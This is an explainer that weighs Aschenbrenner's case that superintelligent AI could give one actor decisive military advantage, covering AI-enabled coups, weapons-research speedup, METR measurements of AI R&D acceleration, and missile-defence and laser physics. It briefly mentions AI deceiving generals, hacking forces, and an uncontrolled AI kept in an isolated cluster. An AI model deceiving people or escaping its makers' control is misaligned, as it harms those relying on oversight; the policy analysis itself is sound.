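# Could superintelligent AI overthrow governments, and should AI labs be locked down? The military and national-security arguments

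## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science and strategy. Nobody has built it yet. Some AI researchers think that whoever builds it first could invent and produce weapons faster than any rival could counter them, and so could overpower any government, even one with nuclear weapons. They conclude that states should guard frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, as closely as they guard nuclear weapons programmes.

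The best-known version of this argument is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on a team seeking ways to control AI smarter than its makers. OpenAI fired him that April. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak, according to The New Atlantis article *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, released with the essays, he says the company also held against him an internal memo that called its defences against foreign spies badly inadequate. His demand for tighter security is therefore older than the essays. When he published them, he was also launching an investment firm that bets on human-level AI arriving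 this decade. That gives him a financial stake in forecasts of rapid progress, though no obvious one in the claims about missiles and submarines.

People well outside the AI industry read the essays. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale notes that Ivanka Trump publicly recommended them, and thinks they did much to make military dominance through AI a background assumption of policy work. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, cites the essays for the view that even a small lead in AI could become decisive. Pruet and colleagues also interviewed senior national-security figures, and none felt confident predicting how AI will change the balance of power.

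### The ideas it relies on

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that begins once AI does the work of AI researchers. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. A machine that designs machines better than people do could design an even better one, and the cycle could repeat until machines were far more intelligent than people. The usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any mental job a skilled person can. Aschenbrenner pictures it as a "drop-in remote worker".

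A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). He had earlier written about a "singleton", a permanent world government with only one decision-making agency. According to Pimpale, Bostrom considered an advantage decisive if its holder could set up a singleton and through it "dictate the future". Bostrom distinguished having this ability from being willing to use it. Pimpale objects that a weapon its owner would never use can hardly count as decisive, and proposes a stricter test. The actor must have both the power and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues to advance.

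The early Cold War shows why the will to use a military advantage matters. For some years, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, urged a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths, and the opportunity ended as the Soviet Union built its own bombers and missiles.

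A decisive advantage is also harder to gain if AI improves slowly and rivals keep pace. Bostrom wrote when many of his colleagues expected AI to run on explicit logic and search, which might take it from human level to superintelligence in hours or weeks. Today's models need long training runs, so Pimpale expects that progress to take months or years, with several projects advancing at once and none of them far ahead.

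A frontier lab has two assets worth stealing, its model weights and its algorithmic insights. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how for training better models, which exist in code, documents and people's heads. A thief can use these insights to build its own models, including better ones later. They are also much harder to contain than weights. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could convey the core of a training recipe to a rival in a one-hour call.

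Nuclear deterrence is the use of threatened retaliation to stop an enemy from attacking. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Nuclear powers generally try to protect this ability by spreading their weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Submarines on patrol are by far the hardest of these to find. A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Pimpale divides second-strike capability into three conditions. Leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough weapons must survive to carry it out, and the damage must matter to the attacker. Anyone who wants a decisive advantage over a nuclear power has to undermine at least one of these conditions. Killing the leadership would undermine the first, tracking down the submarines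 would undermine the second, and an effective missile defence would undermine the third.

### The argument step by step

Aschenbrenner does not number his claims, but they form a sequence.

1. AI automates AI research. Up to 2024, the computing power behind the largest models grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a factor of three, and better algorithms added about as much again. Extending those trends, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in the abstract for a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). AI research would be among the first jobs that AI takes over, because it happens on computers, offers clear measures of success and does not have to wait for factories or fields.

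2. Superintelligence follows. Labs could by then run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, Aschenbrenner tells Patel, and these might fit a decade of progress in machine learning into a year. AI would pass from human level to something vastly smarter within a year or two.

3. Its owners turn it on weapons research and production. *Situational Awareness* describes billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who take military technology through a century of development in less than ten years. They also solve robotics. Factories then need no workers and can build more factories, which turn out missile interceptors by the million and drones by the billion.

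4. The leader outclasses every other military, including those with nuclear weapons.

5. China can compete if it steals weights or insights. In 2024 Aschenbrenner ranked Chinese models with the second tier of American labs. He thought, however, that China could make adequate chips and could build power stations faster than the United States, since over the previous decade it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the whole American grid possesses. What China lacked was the best algorithms. He valued these at ten to a hundred times more computing power, and he thought American labs guarded them so badly that China could simply take them. A stolen copy of an automated AI researcher would be worse still, because China could use it to start an intelligence explosion of its own.

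6. The labs therefore need locking down, with government help and on the scale of a military base. Aschenbrenner concedes in *Situational Awareness* that strict security slows research. He answers that the country does better with 90 per cent of its speed and its secrets intact than with full speed and nothing left to protect.

He wants the lead not only to beat China but also to allow time for safety checks. A country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe. Once it was clear that the democracies would win, he would offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on weapons.

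The argument is modeled on the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed his colleague Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi thought the request absurd but agreed. German scientists, who had ruled out graphite, continued with heavy water, and Aschenbrenner counts this among the main reasons their project failed. He wants AI labs to be similarly secretive about the methods that will take them past today's models.

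### The Gulf War comparison

Much of the military case rests on one historical example, the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its forces had plenty of time to dig in. An attacker would normally want three to five times the defender's manpower against such positions, but the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery. *Situational Awareness* reports that the ground war lasted only 100 hours, and that the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

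Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War at 20 to 30 years. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. An Iraqi engineer could have understood all of this technology. Aschenbrenner uses the example to argue that a generation's lead in familiar kinds of weapons is enough for a one-sided victory, without any miraculous new ones.

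If superintelligence packs a century of military progress into a decade, a rival who trails by two or three calendar years will be 20 to 30 years behind in technology, as far as Iraq was behind the US-led coalition in the Gulf War. This result depends heavily on the speed-up. With five years of progress per calendar year, the same rival would be 10 to 15 years behind, and with two, it would be four to six years behind, which is a common gap between armies.

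Pruet and colleagues apply the same factor of ten to research on undersea sensing. In their illustration, AI speeds up the research by that much from 2030. By 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress, and the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class missile submarines has yet to make its first deployment. They present this as a situation planners might face, not as a forecast.

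The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 used weapons it had already built in quantity and trained its crews to use. Its victory is evidence of how much better weapons help once they are in the field, but it provides little evidence of how fast an army can turn a design into a fielded weapon. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Even with better tank sights, the coalition would have had to weigh the war quite differently if it had faced a few nuclear missiles aimed at its own cities.

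### Nuclear weapons, interceptors and lasers

Aschenbrenner needs further claims to extend the argument to nuclear powers, and *Situational Awareness* makes several. Better sensors could locate the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Swarms of mouse-sized drones could slip across borders and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, creating what he calls "impenetrable missile defense". As an early, small-scale example, he cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of some 300 missiles. He also allows for unforeseen discoveries, such as a way to disable warheads from a distance.

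In his chapter on military power, Aschenbrenner writes about interceptors, and in the interview with Patel he mentions neither lasers nor missile defence. In that interview, he suggests overcoming nuclear weapons with drones, submarine detection and some unknown method of deactivating the warheads. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told The Washington Times (2025) that AI might produce a new anti-missile system that would "remove second strike", but did not specify the technology. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale lists directed-energy weapons, which include lasers, among the possible defences, but the plan he considers feasible relies on interceptors: thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. A laser shield is worth testing in its own right, but its failure would not refute Aschenbrenner's argument.

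He is more confident when the lead is longer. He tells Patel he is "pretty confident" that superintelligence, two years and working robots would produce a 30-year technological lead and an outcome like the Gulf War's. He also describes, as a possibility, a much quicker victory in which a lead of months is enough because the first superintelligent systems can already shut down enemy forces by hacking, design new bioweapons or deceive opposing generals. He draws on the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs for this scenario. This version is faster because it needs no robot factories, but it depends on abilities for which the Gulf War is no precedent.

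### Conquest abroad and seizure at home

Overthrowing a government with AI can mean that a state defeats foreign governments, which is the main subject of Aschenbrenner's essays. It can also mean an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power in its own country by relying on AI instead of human supporters.

The coup comes up in the interview when Patel defends private development. Patel says the owner of a modern fertiliser factory could have blown up ancient Rome, yet nobody today fears fertiliser companies, because many other actors hold power too. Aschenbrenner replies that a fertiliser maker cannot overthrow the US government, while it is "quite plausible" that an AI company with superintelligence could. He sees this as a reason to put the state in charge. Patel objects that a government project would have the same abilities, and a president could misuse them as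 easily as a chief executive. Aschenbrenner answers that the American military could already kill every civilian in the country, but courts, laws and the constitution have restrained it for two centuries.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a group with exclusive control of advanced AI might stage a coup. The group could develop autonomous weapons without human workers, who might raise the alarm, or it could hack the robots and autonomous systems that the state's forces already use. It would not need to control the whole military. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other forces from intervening.

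A coup would require less powerful AI than a conquest. Plotters don't have to find submarines or stop missiles, because nuclear weapons are of little use to a government whose enemy is inside its own capital. Superintelligence that fell well short of defeating Russia or China could still be enough to seize Washington or Beijing. The new ruler might also be very hard to remove. *Situational Awareness* describes dictators whose robotic police and soldiers obey perfectly, which would end the risk of mutiny and revolt.

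### What falls if a step fails

The steps do not all lean on one another equally.

| Claim | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | There is no intelligence explosion. AI improves at a pace set by human researchers, and other states have years to respond. |
| Superintelligence follows quickly | A lead of some months is worth little. Several countries and companies probably advance side by side. |
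| Superintelligence speeds up weapons research and production | The leader has better software but no new arsenal. Only hacking, deception and other methods that need little hardware remain. |
| The leader can defeat nuclear forces | The leader may beat conventional armies, but nuclear powers can still deter it. The danger of a coup is unaffected. |
| Theft would let China catch up | The main reason for a lock-down disappears. Terrorists and smaller states remain a reason to protect weights. |
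| A lock-down would work at a bearable cost | The danger is real, but this remedy is the wrong one. |

Stealing American secrets would help Chinese labs only if they were advanced enough to use them, and guarding those secrets would gain very little if the labs could soon make the same discoveries themselves. Patel makes the second point. Inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time, he says, and if the next method is obvious enough for several American labs to find, Chinese researchers should find it too. Aschenbrenner answers that a delay of even six months or a year would matter enormously, because a year could separate a human-level system from a vastly superhuman one. His case for secrecy therefore depends on a fast intelligence explosion, and his answer to Patel is much weaker if AI improves gradually.

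Some reasons for locking down AI labs do not depend on competition with China. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also wants to keep model weights from North Korea and from terrorists, who could strip out any safeguards, and he regards an isolated computing cluster as the first line of defence against an AI that its makers cannot control. These reasons would still hold even if no lead in AI could ever defeat a nuclear deterrent. They support protecting the weights much more clearly than they support a race.

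Patel also worries that the argument relies on too many successive steps of first-principles reasoning. To use an invented figure, if each of the first five claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A one-in-three chance would be a poor basis for a prediction, but it might still justify a precaution, depending on its drawbacks and on who ends up controlling the technology once the labs are locked down. Aschenbrenner calls the essays his best guess, told concretely so that people take it seriously, and grants that nobody knows the limits of science or what might slow it down.

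## How much could AI speed up the making of new weapons?

Aschenbrenner (2024) expects superintelligence to deliver a century of military progress, which would require progress to run at more than ten times its usual pace for most of a decade. Microsoft's chief executive, quoted by Pruet and colleagues, wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, a tenfold speedup.

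A century of progress can mean that scientists learn in ten years what would otherwise have taken them a hundred, or that an army has weapons in service that it would otherwise have waited a hundred years for. The Gulf War comparison depends on weapons in service, which take much more than knowledge to produce.

### The stages of a weapons programme

A new weapon passes through roughly seven stages. They overlap in practice, and a failed test often sends engineers back to the drawing board.

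| Stage | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Proofs, physical models, searches of the literature | Little, if a computer can check the answer |
| Design | Drawings, simulations, comparison of thousands of variants | Gathering real measurements to check the simulations against |
| Experiment | Choice of experiments, analysis of results | Building apparatus, making samples, waiting |
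| Testing | Planning of trials, replacement of some by simulation | Flights, sea trials, the ageing of explosives and electronics |
| Manufacture | Factory layout, scheduling, control of robots | Machine tools, materials, buildings, electricity |
| Training | Simulators and tutoring; autonomous weapons need no crew | Exercises with whole units |
| Adoption | Staff work, drafts of plans and contracts | Political decisions, budgets, doctrine, trust |

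Even if AI could design a large weapon system in an afternoon, building it could still take years. Shipbuilders formally began the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plan to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

AI should bring its quickest military gains in cyberattack, electronic warfare and drones, because a drone can be built without a shipyard and hacking tools are only software. Its slowest gains should be in submarines, missiles and warheads. Several of Aschenbrenner's claims about defeating nuclear forces depend on huge amounts of hardware, such as millions of interceptors.

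### The bottleneck formula

Computer engineers use a formula known as Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster part improves a whole system:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. A hypothetical 15-year programme might spend 60 per cent of its time (nine years) on design work and six years on everything else. If AI does the design work 100 times faster, those nine years shrink to about a month. The whole programme then takes about 6.1 years, a speed-up of 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/100), or roughly 2.5 times.

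Smarter AI adds almost nothing beyond that point, since designing the weapon instantly would save only one more month. Tripling the speed of the other six years of work would save four years and cut the programme to about 2.1 years, roughly a sevenfold speed-up.

For Aschenbrenner's factor of ten, the 15-year programme would have to finish in 18 months, so everything other than design would have to go more than four times faster. If AI sped up only the thinking, thinking would have to account for at least 90 per cent of the original time.

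This difference affects the size of a military lead. If AI sped up only the design work, a rival three years behind would be about seven years behind in technology. If the rest of the programme also went three times faster, the same rival would be about 21 years behind, close to the gap between Iraq and the coalition in 1991.

The formula assumes that each stage has a fixed length and starts when the last one ends, but in real programmes stages can vary in length and overlap. Good simulations could shorten the slow part by replacing some tests, though faster design could also produce more candidates than the test ranges can handle. A state could also run a hundred programmes in parallel and have a hundred new weapons after six years. That would be formidable, but designers would not yet have learned from how those weapons performed in the field, which is how armies have made much of their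 progress.

### Problems that AI can solve by thinking

For some scientific problems, AI has already removed decades of waiting. Generous and colleagues, who write from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, imagine an analyst ten or fifteen years ago trying to forecast three advances:

- Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predicted structures for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that pace, biologists would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold has since reached.
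- The AI weather model FourCastNet runs up to 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation. Faster hardware alone would not have delivered such a gain until about 2045.
- AI identified nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, while researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year.

They chose these cases for their military relevance. Weather simulation resembles the physics calculations behind modern weapons, and new materials could go into armour, stealth coatings and hypersonic missiles. But all three are advances in prediction, and researchers still have to make a promising compound, shape it into armour and test it against gunfire. FourCastNet also had decades of weather records to learn from, and the designers of an unprecedented weapon would have no comparable data.

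The case for a speed-up is stronger when answers are cheap to check. Generous and colleagues give the examples of designing shaped explosive charges and searching for codebreaking algorithms. They estimate that half a dozen experts might produce one promising idea for breaking a code in a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand in minutes for a few hundred dollars. On those figures, an AI attempt could be a million times less likely to succeed than a human one and still be worth making. AI has since found real weaknesses in older encryption. The advantage is smaller if every attempt needs a missile flight, because a thousand attempts would use up a thousand missiles.

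### What AI can do in late 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. It doubled every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities needed for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests.

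Models do worse at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models are improving at this task too, and METR now rates the newest ones "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier.

In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues called it an open question whether AI could make discoveries as novel as the gene-editing tool CRISPR or the quantum algorithms for breaking codes. In mathematics, it now can. AI does first-rate original work in the field, and in 2026 it solved a series of long-open problems. However, proofs need no laboratory, and a computer can check them. The results are therefore directly relevant to the theory behind a weapon, but hardly relevant to physical problems such as whether its rocket motor will burn evenly.

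AI research is a better guide to how much capable AI can speed up research, because most of the work happens on computers and the companies use their own models heavily. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that the company's progress is about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

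A factor of 1.7 is far below ten, and AI research doesn't have to wait for shipyards. That factor is also rising fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down, AI will be good enough that a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the world's best human ones.

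OpenAI's data suggest more modest progress. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity because of bottlenecks. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that by November the company's agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failing three-quarters of one kind of complex coding task.

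Reliability is a particular weakness of AI agents. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that if agents have to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the tasks they can manage inside OpenAI are 33 times shorter than benchmark results for comparable models suggest. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has not published data of the same quality. Weapons engineering is probably more like daily work at OpenAI than like a benchmark, since much of it concerns parts that fail for undocumented reasons.

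### How the doubts of 2024 have fared

Two months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the prediction of "AGI by 2027" rested on several unsupported assumptions. Kannegieter held that language models could not reason, citing the best model's score of 43 per cent on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84. Kannegieter added that high-quality public training data might run out by about 2028, and that nobody knew how to stop models from inventing facts.

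Later evidence has most weakened Kannegieter's doubt about reasoning. In December 2024, less than five months after the article appeared, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on ARC using a large amount of computing power. The limited supply of text has not halted progress either, partly because models now learn a great deal by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Kannegieter's concern about reliability was better founded. A research agent that builds on its own errors soon becomes useless, and OpenAI's internal figures suggest that this is still a serious limit.

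Forecasters who expected rapid progress have also underestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra (2026) predicted that the longest AI time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. According to the review *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner's dated predictions have held up better for computing and energy than for politics. His prediction of when AGI will arrive can't be judged yet.

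### Robots and the industrial explosion

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, superintelligence solves robotics early. The scenario depends on this because, by the bottleneck formula, even perfect design leaves six years of other work in the 15-year example. Robots could shorten that work by running workshops and factories round the clock and building many prototypes at once, so that engineers could run tests in parallel instead of one after another.

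A larger speedup could come from an industrial explosion, a rapid rise in physical production that begins once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. Its pace depends on how quickly the whole system can double, including the mines, power stations and chip plants that supply the factories. A country with 10,000 capable robots would need a little over 13 doublings to reach 100 million. That would take just over three years if the system doubled every three months, but more than 26 years if it doubled every two years.

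Nobody has measured how long a robot economy would take to double in size, because none exists. Superintelligence could shorten that time with simpler designs and better coordination, but it would have to start with the world's existing mines and machine tools. Aschenbrenner himself expects that building computing power for AI will require an "intense" industrial mobilisation, with American electricity production growing by tens of per cent. A robot economy would need power and materials on top of that.

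Factory robots would also have to be very reliable. If a robot got each step of a job right 96 per cent of the time and nobody corrected its mistakes, it would complete a twenty-step job only 44 per cent of the time. Success in a simulation is weak evidence that a real robot would be reliable enough, because simulated joints don't wear out.

Robots that only move and sort parts would be somewhat useful in an arms factory, but a self-expanding arms industry would need robots that can also machine turbine blades, wire guidance systems and repair one another.

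### The adoption problem

Armed forces also have to buy a new weapon, trust it and reorganise themselves around it. For their OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed retired generals, former White House officials and leaders of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The interviewees often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared the armed forces to someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut, and said that AI's military impact depends less on the technology than on "the assimilation process".

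In late 2025, according to Generous and colleagues, American national-security agencies could make little use of the most powerful models for much of their most important work, because they lacked the computing infrastructure and could not buy quickly enough. In China, by contrast, the army and the AI companies already worked closely together. Even pure software can take years to spread. Pruet and colleagues note that even if mathematicians had quickly found encryption able to withstand quantum computers, organisations would have needed many years to switch to it.

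People create most of these delays and can remove them. The US Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years later and without any AI. A government that believed it was about to lose a war, or a dictator with no parliament to consult, could skip many of the usual steps, though more of the weapons would then fail in use. Autonomous weapons would also remove the need to train crews.

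Slow adoption also hurts the defender. In the undersea-sensing illustration, the science of 2040 would already be fifty years beyond the level expected when the Columbia-class submarines retire. Pruet and colleagues support the example with real work, including the use of AI to search for superconductors that could make magnetic sensors more practical, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. An attacker would still have to build such sensors and spread them across the oceans, but a navy that needs decades to replace a submarine cannot safely wait to see whether a rival succeeds.

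It is hard to say how likely any of this is. The questions Pruet and colleagues most want answered include when AI will speed up militarily important science, how much computing power that will take, and whether computing will become a decisive resource for national power. They found very few measurements of AI's effect on science so far. Some experts expect AI to harm science. Kapoor and Narayanan, whom they quote, warn that AI could make good predictions from flawed theories and so keep scientists attached to those theories for longer. Pruet also co-wrote the Los Alamos paper, so the two sources are not independent. OpenAI also gains commercially when governments treat AI as strategically vital.

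AI may make major discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders can observe very little. Science has so far needed many people and large investments, which gave rivals some warning. If AI removes that need, rivals may not learn of a new weapon until its owner starts to build and test it.

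## Could lasers and interceptors stop a nuclear missile attack?

Aschenbrenner's claim about missile defence is easier to check than his other claims about overcoming nuclear weapons, because the United States has worked on missile defence for about seven decades and physicists have published detailed studies of what a shield would need.

A shield against nuclear weapons has to be almost perfect. If it has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 100 warheads, its chance of stopping all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one.

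The 99 per cent success rate that Aschenbrenner cites from Iran's 2024 attack on Israel combines ballistic missiles with slow drones and cruise missiles. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines only the ballistic missiles, of which Iran launched about 120. About half failed on their own, and the defenders stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. The defenders had advance warning, and the missiles flew at less than half the speed of an intercontinental warhead.

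### What a defence can do in each phase of flight

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launched from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. Its engines burn only at the start, and the warhead coasts the rest of the way like a thrown stone.

| Phase | Length | What helps the defence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost: the engines burn | 3 to 5 minutes | The missile is bright, fragile and still in one piece | Very little time |
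| Midcourse: the warhead coasts through space | 20 to 30 minutes | There is time for more than one attempt | Decoys |
| Terminal: the warhead re-enters the atmosphere | Less than a minute | Air resistance strips away light decoys | Each interceptor site protects only a small area |

A hit in the boost phase can stop every warhead on the missile at once. But sensors need 30 to 45 seconds to confirm a launch and another 15 to 20 to determine where the missile is heading. An interceptor rocket then has to launch from within about 500 kilometres. Ships could just about get close enough to intercept some North Korean missiles, but not those launched from fields deep inside Russia or China, so designers keep returning to satellite-based defences.

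In the midcourse phase, there is no air to slow anything down, so a balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many such balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. The attacker can also blind the defender's radars with a nuclear explosion. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, and radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it.

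The only system that now defends the continental United States against ICBMs works in this phase. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California and has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, all of them scripted. Its operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, so about ten such objects would use up all 44. Each interceptor of the next model will carry several homing devices and cost more than half a billion dollars. The new model passed two tests in the summer of 2026 after an 18-month delay, as Novelly (2026) reported in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*.

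In the terminal phase, the air removes the light decoys only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes. Interceptors based nearby might save a city or a command post, but a country would need them almost everywhere.

### How a laser destroys a missile

A laser beam reaches a missile almost instantly, because light covers 1,000 kilometres in about three thousandths of a second. The beam heats a patch of the missile's skin until the metal weakens. Pressure in the fuel tank, or the strain of acceleration, then tears the missile apart. This works only in the boost phase. Afterwards the laser would have to destroy the warhead itself, which has a heat shield for re-entry.

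Even a perfect laser beam spreads out with distance. The width of the spot it makes is roughly:

spot diameter ≈ 2.44 × wavelength × distance / mirror width

Suppose a satellite carries a one-megawatt laser with a wavelength of one micrometre and a mirror four metres wide, and fires at a missile 1,000 kilometres away. The beam makes a spot about 0.6 metres across, with an area of about 2,900 square centimetres, so each square centimetre receives about 340 watts. The laser needs about 3 seconds to deliver one kilojoule per square centimetre and about 30 seconds to deliver ten kilojoules.

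How much heat a missile can withstand depends on how it is built. Melting an aluminium sheet two millimetres thick takes roughly 0.6 kilojoules per square centimetre, and a pressurised tank would burst before its wall melted. But bare metal reflects most of the light, so the laser has to deliver much more energy than the metal absorbs.

The plans for the Airborne Laser, an American aircraft, provide a second check. Its three-megawatt beam was supposed to disable a liquid-fuel ICBM up to about 600 kilometres away, or a solid-fuel one up to about 300, by shining on it for 5 to 20 seconds. The laser had a 1.5-metre mirror and a wavelength of 1.3 micrometres. Putting these numbers into the formula gives roughly 1 to 5 kilojoules per square centimetre for the liquid-fuel missile and 5 to 19 for the solid-fuel one. The example's range of 1 to 10 is therefore reasonable, but for solid-fuel missiles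 it favours the defence.

A real laser would perform worse than the formula predicts. About a sixth of the light falls outside the spot. Holding the beam steady to within ten centimetres at 1,000 kilometres is like keeping a pointer on a small coin 100 kilometres away. A missile near the end of its burn moves at about six kilometres a second, so the laser must also aim some 40 metres ahead of where its sensors show the target. Water vapour, dust and turbulence also interfere with a laser on the ground, a ship or a low-flying aircraft.

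The attacker can make a missile harder to destroy with a laser by adding a heat-resistant coating. Spinning the missile also helps, because it spreads the heat around the whole circumference and multiplies the heated area by about three.

### How many lasers would 100 missiles take?

Suppose an attacker launches 100 missiles at once from the same region, each with a three-minute boost phase. The table assumes that the lasers fire from the first second and need no time to switch targets.

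| | Missile fails at 1 kJ per cm² | Missile fails at 10 kJ per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each missile | 3 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Missiles per laser in three minutes | about 60 | about 6 |
| Lasers needed within range | 2 | 17 |
| Satellites needed in orbit | about 400 | about 3,300 |

The last row is so much larger because satellites cannot hover over a missile field. In a low orbit about 500 kilometres up, each one circles the Earth in about an hour and a half. With a reach of 1,000 kilometres, it covers roughly half a per cent of the Earth's surface, so if the satellites are evenly spread, only about one in 190 is in range when the missiles rise. Well-chosen orbits might halve the total.

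Detection alone would take about the first 45 seconds. Allowing for that delay raises the number of lasers needed in range to 3 for the soft missiles and 22 for the hard ones, and the number needed in orbit to about 600 and 4,200. If the attacker doubles the number of missiles in the same fields, the defender has to roughly double the number of lasers in orbit.

Better technology would help a great deal. A ten-metre mirror would concentrate the beam more than six times as strongly, cutting the time needed on a hard missile to about five seconds. The James Webb Space Telescope already has a 6.5-metre mirror in space, although it took more than two decades and about $10 billion to build. A one-megawatt laser that turned a third of its electricity into light would use only about 150 kilowatt-hours in three minutes, as much as two electric cars can store. It would also have to get rid of two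 megawatts of waste heat.

### Forty years of laser weapons

President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, hoping to make nuclear missiles useless. Its scientists worked on lasers and particle beams, and later on Brilliant Pebbles, a swarm of small interceptors in orbit. In 1987 an American Physical Society study group examined the beam weapons. It concluded that most of the crucial components had to improve by several orders of magnitude, and that researchers would need a decade or more to find out whether such weapons could work.

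The initiative never produced a shield. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026), which strongly favours missile defence, credits it with tremendous technical advances but concedes that the United States still has no boost-phase defence. Several later projects tried to provide one, but none got past development, according to CSIS's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2022).

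The Airborne Laser, a chemical laser of about a megawatt fitted into a Boeing 747, came closest. In February 2010 it destroyed a short-range liquid-fuel missile in its boost phase off California. The Pentagon cancelled the programme the following year, after spending about $5 billion. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, had told Congress that the laser would have to be 20 to 30 times more powerful to work from a safe distance.

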